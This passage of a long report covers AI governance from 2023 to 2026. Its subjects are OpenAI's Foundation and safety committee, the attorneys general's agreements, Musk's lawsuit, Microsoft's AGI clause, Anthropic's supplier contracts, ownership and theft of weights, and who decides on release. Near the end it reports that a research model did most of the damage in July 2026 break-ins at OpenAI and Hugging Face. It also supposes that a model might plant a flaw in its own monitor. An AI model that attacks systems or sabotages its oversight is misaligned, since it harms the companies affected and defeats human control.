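Directors can still consider money by treating it as part of the mission. A director could argue that OpenAI needs the income to pay for safety research, or that a delay would help a less careful competitor. Either argument might be sincere, and a court would struggle to distinguish it from concern about the company's value. The duty therefore probably does more to protect directors who want to delay than to restrain those who want to move quickly.

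The scope of the duty is also unclear. Under the memorandum, it covers everything the Foundation's safety committee decides, but OpenAI has not publicly explained what else counts as a safety or security issue. The duty might or might not cover a contract with an army or a decision to lay off safety researchers.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models and can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow. The memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

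That contract and the September 2024 board resolution setting out the committee's authority are not public, so although outsiders know the committee can stop a release, they don't know exactly which earlier decisions need its approval.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. When OpenAI made it an independent board committee in September 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026.

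Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model. He said it had also often caused delays by asking for more information before a final review, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is decent evidence that the committee does more than approve what executives send it. But he gave too little detail to show how serious the delays were, and requests that nobody resisted tested the committee's power much less than Altman's dismissal tested the board's in 2023.

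The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had any staff of their own. Without staff, they depend on the company to tell them what is going wrong inside it. The Foundation could address this by requesting help from the company, which must provide reasonable staff and services free of charge. If the two boards disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

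The OpenAI Foundation may not see oversight as its main job. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have been speaking loosely. Still, most of the Foundation's visible activity has been grantmaking. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) described how the Foundation was starting to use its new resources. That month, the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By September 2026 it had hired people to run its grants but had no chief executive.

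### What the attorneys general can enforce

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that materially weakens the Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The 21 days start only once the attorney general has all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. He must also get advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. Delaware secured advance notice of significant changes in governance. Senior people from the company must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet them twice a year.

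The 21 days allow time to negotiate or prepare a lawsuit, but neither official can veto a change. To stop one, California's attorney general would have to persuade a court that it broke the memorandum or charity law. The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes over the memorandum, which neither side can end without the other's consent.

OpenAI and the attorney general are the only parties to the memorandum. An employee who thinks OpenAI has broken it can write to the attorney general, but probably cannot sue under it. The attorney general also cannot use the memorandum to take over the committee's job. He could sue if OpenAI took away the committee's power to halt a release. If the committee kept that power and chose not to use it, he would have to show that the Foundation's directors had broken their duty to the mission, which is much harder.

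Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's conduct against the agreements in September 2026. It judged the company potentially in breach of three promises about the mission-only duty, support for the nonprofit and the independence of directors. It could only presume that OpenAI was keeping many of the others, because nothing about them was public. Not For Private Gain is a committed critic of OpenAI, but it also gave the company credit where it found evidence, for example on the committee's delays. It could not find out whether the committee had known about the problems that led to that summer's attack on Hugging Face.

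### Two boards with mostly the same members

The most common objection to the new structure is that the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen said the nonprofit's control "is illusory", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. He saw "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The nonprofit's board had dismissed the chief executive two years earlier, but he returned to the job, which somewhat supports Weissman's argument.

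Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, considers the final agreements stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors sitting on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The overlap between the two boards matters most if the Foundation needs to replace the company's directors, because most of the people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves. They might do it, but they would first have to conclude that they had supervised the company badly.

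Having the same directors on both boards also matters when the two organisations have different financial interests. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. If OpenAI issued new shares for this, every existing owner's percentage would shrink, and the Foundation's would fall from 26% to 24.7%. If the shares came from the Foundation alone, its stake would fall to 21% and Microsoft's would stay the same. OpenAI has not said which it intends. A director on both boards would owe a duty to each side in that negotiation.

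The conflict is smaller on safety, because directors have to put the mission first on both boards. Sharing directors also has an advantage, because people who attend the company's meetings learn about its plans early. A separate board could easily become as poorly informed as OpenAI's directors felt in 2023. The agreements require directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their duties, although the company's own compliance officer helps provide it.

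OpenAI mainly answers the objection by pointing to Kolter, the committee's chair. The agreements bar the chair from being a director of the company, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings and must receive the information that its directors get. He can therefore follow the company's decisions without sharing responsibility for its profits. He can warn of a problem, but he cannot outvote the rest of the Foundation's board.

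The attorneys general required OpenAI to add, within a year, a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board. As the deadline approached, OpenAI had instead added two people to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. In September 2026, the Foundation appointed Christiano. He led research at OpenAI until 2021 on making AI systems act as people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on the same problem. He was also advising the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he was to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

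Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company. According to the Foundation, he is one of its directors but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. A full seat on the company's board would not have met the attorneys general's condition.

Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's version, which requires two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. A strict reading could require someone who was already on the nonprofit's board in October 2025 to leave the company's board. The two versions seem to have the same purpose, so his appointment probably satisfies California's too. He also knows far more about the technical risks than most directors, which may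 be more useful to the committee than a second independent vote.

### What Musk asked the court to do

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024 and filed a new suit in federal court that August. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared plan for a nonprofit that would develop AI for the good of humanity. Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

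The first of the two main claims was breach of charitable trust. A person who gives property for a particular charitable purpose can create a trust, which requires the recipient to use the property for that purpose. Musk had to show that his communications with Altman and Brockman around OpenAI's founding had created such a trust, and that they had later breached it. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's donations had no conditions attached. Musk's own attempt in 2017 to set up a for-profit company under his control did not help his case.

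Musk's second claim was unjust enrichment, meaning the defendants had gained, at another's expense, something they could not fairly keep. He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach the trust.

News reports differ on how much money Musk sought, and no court ever decided on a sum. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, gives $150 billion, The Decoder gives $134 billion, and Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* says only "hundreds of billions". The $134 billion figure matches the top of a range that Musk's expert calculated in January 2026 for the combined gains of OpenAI and Microsoft. The $150 billion figure seems to be a later or rounder number for the same claim.

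In April 2026, Musk asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity, the OpenAI Foundation, rather than to him. The Foundation owned about 26% of the company, so it would have indirectly paid part of the damages itself. If the company had paid it $100 billion and fallen in value by the same amount, the Foundation's shares would have lost about $26 billion, leaving it about $74 billion better off. Microsoft, the employees and the other investors would have lost that $74 billion.

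His other demands would have done more to change who controlled OpenAI's systems. He wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure and remove Altman from the board. A judge who agreed would have had to decide what should replace a company with thousands of employees and many billions of dollars in outside investment.

### A verdict about the deadline

Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours on 18 May and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so the decision was the judge's. She adopted the finding immediately and dismissed both main claims as untimely, along with the claim against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case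 on the spot.

Goldman reports that the time limit was three years, which puts the cutoff for the federal lawsuit of August 2024 at August 2021. By then OpenAI had been running its capped-profit company for more than two years, and Microsoft had invested in it. Both facts were public, so it is understandable that jurors thought Musk could have sued earlier.

The court therefore never decided whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken one, or whether they had enriched themselves unfairly. Nor did it rule that the restructuring of October 2025 was good for the charity. Musk wrote after the verdict that there was "no question" they had stolen a charity and that the only question was when, but the court had not ruled on that claim.

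Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because "creating a precedent to loot charities is incredibly destructive to charitable giving". The reports from May mention no filing, so it is unclear whether he has appealed. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn factual findings supported by good evidence. Even if Musk won on that point, he would still have to prove the rest of his case.

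### Who can hold a charity to its promises

Donors usually cannot sue a charity for changing direction. The money is no longer theirs, and a charity with thousands of donors could hardly function if each could take it to court. A donor generally needs further grounds to sue, such as a condition attached to the gift. That is why Musk's case depended on whether he and the other founders had created a trust, and why OpenAI insisted that the donations came with no conditions.

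An attorney general does not need such a promise to sue. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California gives Bonta primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. Neither needs to have donated anything or suffered a loss. California also gives its attorney general more time, allowing ten years to bring many cases over charitable assets.

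The attorneys general can also intervene before the damage happens. They got a binding agreement before OpenAI finished restructuring, without a trial, while Musk was asking a judge in 2026 to undo the restructuring after it was done.

A donor does have one advantage over attorneys general, since he may care enough to spend years in court. Attorneys general have many other cases and can decide not to act. They also answer to voters in one state. The first promise in California's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there, and the document mentions jobs and tax revenue several times. A Californian official can reasonably want these things, but they have little to do with whether AGI benefits people in Kenya or Peru.

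Musk had mixed motives, because he owned a rival AI company that would have gained if OpenAI had been forced to reorganise. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. Six months later, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, on condition that the information OpenAI had given him was accurate and complete. He reserved all his rights, so he could still act if the information was false.

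Even so, the public learned things from Musk's lawsuit that it had not learned from the attorneys general, who meet with OpenAI in private. Kolter testified about the committee's delays because Musk had sued OpenAI over a different issue.

### Selling shares to the public

The verdict removed one obstacle to a stock market listing. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed draft paperwork to list, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). The company had not decided when to list and said it might be a while, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". In September, Estrada's *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026) reported that Altman had told Fortune OpenAI would not rush. Brockman said on 4 November that he expected the company to be ready to list in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects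 to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. New shareholders could own most of the company and still have no power to choose its directors, as long as the Foundation kept its Class N shares and did not approve new shares that carry a vote on directors. Investors might pay less for shares without that vote, which would give OpenAI a reason to change the terms.

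Most of the Foundation directors voting on any such change would also be directors of the company selling the shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the safety committee's contract would both remain in force after a listing.

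## 2023 to 2026: Control through model weights, licences and data centres

The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, but Microsoft's contract lets it use OpenAI's models through 2032, whoever those directors are. Anthropic also depends on other companies, mainly for computers. Amazon and Google have no general vote from their combined 28% of its shares, but they own many of the machines that run Claude.

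### What it means to own a model

A model's weights are stored as computer files. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody keeps a register of who owns weights like the ones governments keep for land, so a company relies on secrecy, contracts and possibly copyright to control them.

Under trade secret law, a company can sue anyone who steals valuable information, or who knowingly accepts it from the thief, if the company took reasonable steps to keep it secret. This protection largely disappears once the information is public. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, such as employees and customers. Copyright would bind everyone, including a stranger who found the files online, but it may not cover weights, because American copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the training data and design the model, but an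 automatic process sets the weights. A company could argue that the engineers' choices were creative enough to qualify, and a defendant would answer that no person wrote the weights.

People who say that a company "owns" a model may mean that it has legal title, a copy of the weights, a licence to use them or the computers to run them. Each of these can belong to someone different. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with the delayed release, has title to a model and licenses it to a firm that makes hospital software. The software firm has no servers, so it pays a hosting company, which stores a copy of the weights and runs the model on machines rented from a data centre owner. The software firm may use the model although it has never had the files, and the hosting company may run the files it holds only for the software firm. The data centre owner has no rights to the model but can shut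 down the machines running it.

If Larkfield discovers the model is dangerous and ends the licence, the software firm has to stop using it and tell the hosting company to delete its copy. If the hosting company doesn't delete it, Larkfield can sue, but the model keeps running until a court acts. The data centre owner could shut the model down the same day, but it has no contract with Larkfield and may not want to lose a paying tenant over somebody else's dispute.

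Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX similarly separates ownership of the models from ownership of the machines. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models, according to the SpaceX filing quoted in *How long is Anthropic's lease with SpaceX?* (2026). But running Claude on SpaceX's machines requires putting a copy of the weights there, so Anthropic also has to trust its own security measures and SpaceX's good behaviour.

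### Microsoft and the AGI clause, 2019 to 2023

Microsoft wanted more from OpenAI than payment for computing power. Before Microsoft first invested, its technology chief, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips that run AI models. OpenAI was also considering other suppliers, and a Microsoft executive noted that OpenAI's people had been seen near Amazon's headquarters, according to emails quoted by GeekWire. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion in a series of agreements to license OpenAI's technology, California Insider reports.

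The first agreement, in 2019, gave Microsoft commercial rights only until OpenAI achieved AGI. The 36-page contract, which became public as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). In its public announcement that July, OpenAI had used a different standard, describing AGI as a system that could reach world-expert level in a field and master more fields than any one human. OpenAI later said that its nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI.

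The AGI clause gave OpenAI's nonprofit a way to keep the most powerful system from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. It also gave each side a financial reason to misjudge whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI could free itself from Microsoft by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft would lose its rights if it agreed with the declaration.

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Information reported this in December 2024, as Willison recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). Microsoft would therefore keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could generate that much profit.

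The new test was easier to apply than the old one, but it measured earning potential rather than ability. A system that did most office jobs better than people would be AGI under the 2019 definition, but it might fail the 2023 test if competitors sold similar systems cheaply and kept its earnings low. A very profitable system for selling advertisements could pass the 2023 test without being generally intelligent. Because the test used potential earnings, the companies could still have argued over a forecast.

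### Microsoft's new terms in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Microsoft (2025) did not say who would choose the experts. Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Until AGI, those rights would stay exclusive, and OpenAI could sell direct access to its models only through Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

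Microsoft had a shorter claim on OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, which would end in 2030 or earlier if the panel verified AGI. Research included models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use, so once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI could apparently keep a new system from Microsoft by not turning it into a product. But weights did not generally count as research, so Microsoft kept its rights to the weights of released models.

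Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared that AGI had been achieved, it had to accept limits on computing power, though these were far above what companies were then using to train leading models. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

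In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's own chips. According to a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026), Microsoft's exclusive licence and the process for determining AGI had not changed. Any "stateless" requests in OpenAI's work with Amazon, in which the system keeps no memory between requests, would have to run on Azure. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers.

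On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud company (Microsoft, 2026). New products would still normally appear on Azure first. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took these words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* gives the same interpretation.

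Suppose OpenAI declares AGI in 2028. Under the 2019 contract, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights. Under the October 2025 terms, if the panel agreed, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity, revenue share and claim on research, but could have kept using the models for four more years. Under the April 2026 terms, the declaration would change neither the licence nor the payments. The companies did not mention research in April, so the panel may still have a small role there.

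This gave OpenAI and Microsoft more certainty and left neither with much reason to argue in bad faith about the meaning of AGI. The nonprofit lost its contractual means of keeping AGI from Microsoft. That loss may be smaller than it sounds, because Microsoft had $13 billion at stake and would probably have gone to court over any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. Judges would then have had to define AGI while the system was already in use.

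Two days after the April amendment, Musk asked in court whether people really wanted Microsoft to control AGI. Microsoft cannot direct OpenAI's research or stop a release, so "control" is too strong a word. Its licence matters more if OpenAI releases a model, then discovers that it is dangerous and withdraws it. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has authority over OpenAI, but Microsoft has its own right to use the model on its own computers. The contract may require Microsoft to stop too, perhaps under the "guardrails", but neither company has published such a rule.

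### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic has several suppliers, whereas OpenAI for years had mainly one. After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company's stock and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Their Class N shares carry no vote on general matters, unlike OpenAI's Class N shares, which let its Foundation appoint every director. Broadcom, Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, which already supplied Anthropic directly or through partners, also bought non-voting shares at the listing.

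Amazon and Google get most of their influence from contracts. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and it spent 55% of that, or about $9 billion, on computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

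Some of these sums are minimums that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the computers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so it pays later if a data centre is late. The SpaceX figure of $120.5 billion is a maximum, and the final sum may be much lower.

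AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $671.5 billion in Anthropic computing contracts and classes $441.7 billion of that, about two-thirds, as impossible to cancel. Anthropic can still leave the Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreements if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. AIStockWire could not make the same comparison for OpenAI, which has no public filing and has not disclosed cancellation terms for most of its contracts.

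If Anthropic held back a release for safety reasons, it would still owe the minimum payments. Larkfield faced the same pressure during its ninety-day delay.

### Funding with conditions

Suppliers also lend Anthropic money and buy its shares, often on conditions. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's funding depends partly on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is likely to miss them.

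AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. It bought half of that at the listing, before Anthropic had to reach those milestones. Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the same time, which reduced the amount Anthropic could still request under their funding agreement from $20 billion to $10 billion. These purchases made Anthropic a little more independent, since neither company can attach conditions to money it has already paid.

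Broadcom's role is the most complicated. Its leases with Anthropic come to $161.2 billion, as Rijo reports in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026). Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, or promises to pay later, in place of rent on chips. Anthropic never receives this money as cash. The interest rate is 9% a year on notes issued in normal conditions and 13% on those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Every quarter the interest joins the debt. After a year, $1 billion of rent therefore becomes

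$1 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)⁴, or about $1.093 billion, at the normal rate, and

$1 billion × (1 + 0.13/4)⁴, or about $1.136 billion, at the higher one.

The penalty is $43 million in the first year for each billion, which is a burden but would hardly decide whether Anthropic releases a model. The terms covering what happens if Anthropic does not pay its rent could matter more. No public evidence shows that a supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic, and Zinner points out that their existence "does not show" that one has.

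### Whether a cloud company could switch Anthropic off

A cloud company can physically cut off a customer within minutes, but whether this is lawful depends on the contract. Standard cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer who doesn't pay, breaks the law or endangers other customers. Anthropic may have negotiated better protection because it has promised to spend $121.3 billion, far more than most customers, but Rijo notes that large parts of its commercial agreements are secret.

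A provider that cut Anthropic off without a legal reason would take a large risk. Anthropic could sue and ask a judge to order the service restored. If the provider still refused, that would presumably be a breach serious enough to let Anthropic leave, and Google, for example, could lose its whole minimum payment. Google and Amazon would also reduce the value of their own shares in Anthropic. Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic investment in one quarter of 2026.

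Google also has a reason to cut Anthropic off, because Google DeepMind's models compete with Claude. If it did, Anthropic would still have Claude's weights and could run them on machines from Amazon, Microsoft or SpaceX, though with less capacity, and it might have to turn customers away. Moving would also take time, because Google and Amazon design their own chips and engineers have to adapt software to each kind. To cut off all of Anthropic's computing power, several competing companies would have to act together, or a government would have to order them to.

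SpaceX is the supplier most open about wanting to be able to withdraw its computing power. In May 2026, Musk leased Anthropic one of the world's largest AI data centres, three months after calling the company "evil". He wrote on X that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did things that harmed humanity. Willison (2026) assumed in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

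It is unclear whether the contract contains such a right. SpaceX did not mention it in the press release, according to *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026). A social media post does not normally change a signed contract, so Musk could not rely on the post alone. But he may not need the right, because SpaceX can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 without citing any harm. If it did so on the first possible day, Anthropic would keep the machines until at least April under one agreement and until about the end of May under the other.

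Musk has given a more ordinary reason for wanting the computers back: SpaceX might need them itself. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* quotes him as saying that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for a short term. SpaceX's listing document, excerpted by Willison (2026), shows that the company was training its own Grok 5 in one of the two data centres that Anthropic uses. Musk promised a "reasonable off-ramp" and said he would not leave Anthropic stranded, but nobody has published a contract term that defines that off-ramp.

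Andrew Moore, who used to run AI for Google's cloud business, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now". That is true of a laboratory with one supplier, but Anthropic has at least four, and Moore expected it to have contingency plans for losing one.

### Theft and leaks

A company's contracts with its suppliers don't prevent someone from stealing its model weights. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast office connection. If the company limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, copying them takes more than nine days, so security staff are much more likely to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. They don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and they slow down the company's own engineers.

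Meta lost control of the weights of its LLaMA model in 2023 without anyone breaking into its computers. That February it offered the model to researchers who applied for access and accepted terms restricting its use. Within about a week, somebody had posted a link to the files on an internet forum. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the weights had already been copied by people who had never agreed to those terms.

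Trade secret law is supposed to fill this gap because it applies even to people who never signed an agreement, but xAI has found it hard to use. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former xAI employees who joined OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code. Federal judge Rita Lin dismissed one version of the suit in February 2026. The next version focused on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer at xAI, and on secrets about Grok.

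On 15 June Lin dismissed that version too, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. She thought another attempt would be futile, so she dismissed the case "with prejudice", which means xAI cannot bring the same claims again.

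The ruling was about what a company must show to hold a competitor responsible. It did not clear Li or decide whether anyone can own model weights. The requirement is sensible, since otherwise any laboratory could sue whoever hired its former staff. But a company that suspects a rival has its secrets usually can't see what happens inside the rival, so it may be unable to show who knew what. Even if it wins, it gets money or a court order, and neither makes anyone forget the secrets. A lawsuit is also mostly useless when the thief is a foreign intelligence service.

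### Publishing the weights

A company can also give up control deliberately by releasing an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one, DeepSeek V4, in April 2026, and Willison called it "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". If a customer runs V4 on its own machines, the model will work as before even if DeepSeek goes bankrupt, raises its prices or falls out with the customer's government.

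The same independence makes the release impossible to undo. DeepSeek can delete the files from its own site, but it doesn't know everyone who copied them and has no access to their computers. If researchers later discover that V4 is good at something dangerous, DeepSeek can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it. They can also train the model further to remove its refusals, which takes far less computing power than building it did.

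A licence can forbid harmful uses of a published model, but to enforce it the company has to find the user and persuade a court that the licence is valid. If copyright does not cover weights, which is uncertain, the licence may not bind someone who got them from a third party and never agreed to its terms.

A company's licence agreements may restrict whether it can publish a model's weights. Under its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI can release open-weight models that "meet requisite capability criteria", but the companies have not described those criteria. Microsoft had a commercial interest in limiting such releases, since customers who can download a model have less need to rent it from Azure.

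Supporters of open release argue that it prevents any one founder, supplier or government from deciding alone who gets to use AI. Musk made a similar argument in OpenAI's first year. The argument is strong for models that can do only limited harm, but weaker for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because after open release no one, however careful, has the power to stop its use.

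Open release also spreads power less evenly than its supporters suggest. Anyone can download a very large model, but running it quickly for many users takes expensive servers, which most people would have to rent from a cloud company. Those companies could refuse to host a model that turned out to be dangerous, and a government could order them to refuse. This check weakens as chips improve and engineers find ways to run the same weights on cheaper machines.

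## 2025 and 2026: Who decides on release, internal use and shutdown

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and a model on the company's own servers can do harm before anyone switches it off. The large AI companies have therefore written safety frameworks, which are rules for testing models and deciding whether to use or release them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly include conditions for halting development and arrangements for accountability. The companies differ more on who makes the decision.

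### Who approves a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company, can only recommend safeguards under the *Preparedness Framework*. Chief executive Sam Altman can overrule the group, and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can overrule Altman if it learns of a problem in time.

At Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. Before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic may then delay the model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use, according to Sharma.

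Anthropic's board and trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger of other companies' models. This extra approval is sensible because executives under commercial pressure will find the argument attractive, and if every company used it, each could release a dangerous model because the others had.

It is less clear whether the board or the executives would win a disagreement at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate for executives to defer to the board on such decisions. The board could presumably still forbid a release, since it can dismiss the chief executive.

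The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025 are vaguer about who decides. Google DeepMind required a corporate governance body to approve the safety case (a structured safety argument) before general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities. Meta left the judgement to senior decision-makers. xAI said it intended to assign an owner to each risk, and that it would temporarily shut down a system if running it made a catastrophe materially more likely. None of the three let an outsider forbid a release. At Meta and xAI, whoever decides ultimately answers to a founder whom shareholders cannot outvote.

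Companies sometimes hold models back. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Governments can also influence a release without a formal role in the company's process. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one by one.

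### Models at work inside the company

Companies usually use their strongest models internally before outsiders see them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

The move from research to use by employees may be the most important step for control. During research, OpenAI trains its models without internet access. Employees can then use a model that has access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. A model that helps write the company's software could, for example, put a flaw in the program that monitors it.

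OpenAI's rules apply mainly to release. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards before deployment. OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even for models it doesn't plan to release, but only at the next level, "Critical".

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. That seems to cover a model that evades its supervisors, but it is less clear whether it covers an executive who uses an obedient model to cause serious harm. The framework states that a model with acceptable risks "may be approved for continued development and internal use", without naming the person who approves it. It refers readers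 to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on deployment decisions.

The break-ins of July 2026 show why a veto over releases is not enough. The model that did most of the damage to OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a committee that reviewed only releases would not have reviewed it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now says that its advisory group may check decisions at every stage and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

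OpenAI has also proposed more paperwork before training continues, and I would not dismiss paperwork here.

A safety case is a written safety argument that someone has to sign, and others can later check whether it was true. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any of the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and feedback. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because OpenAI could not yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

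In November, four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began assessing OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### OpenAI's two pauses

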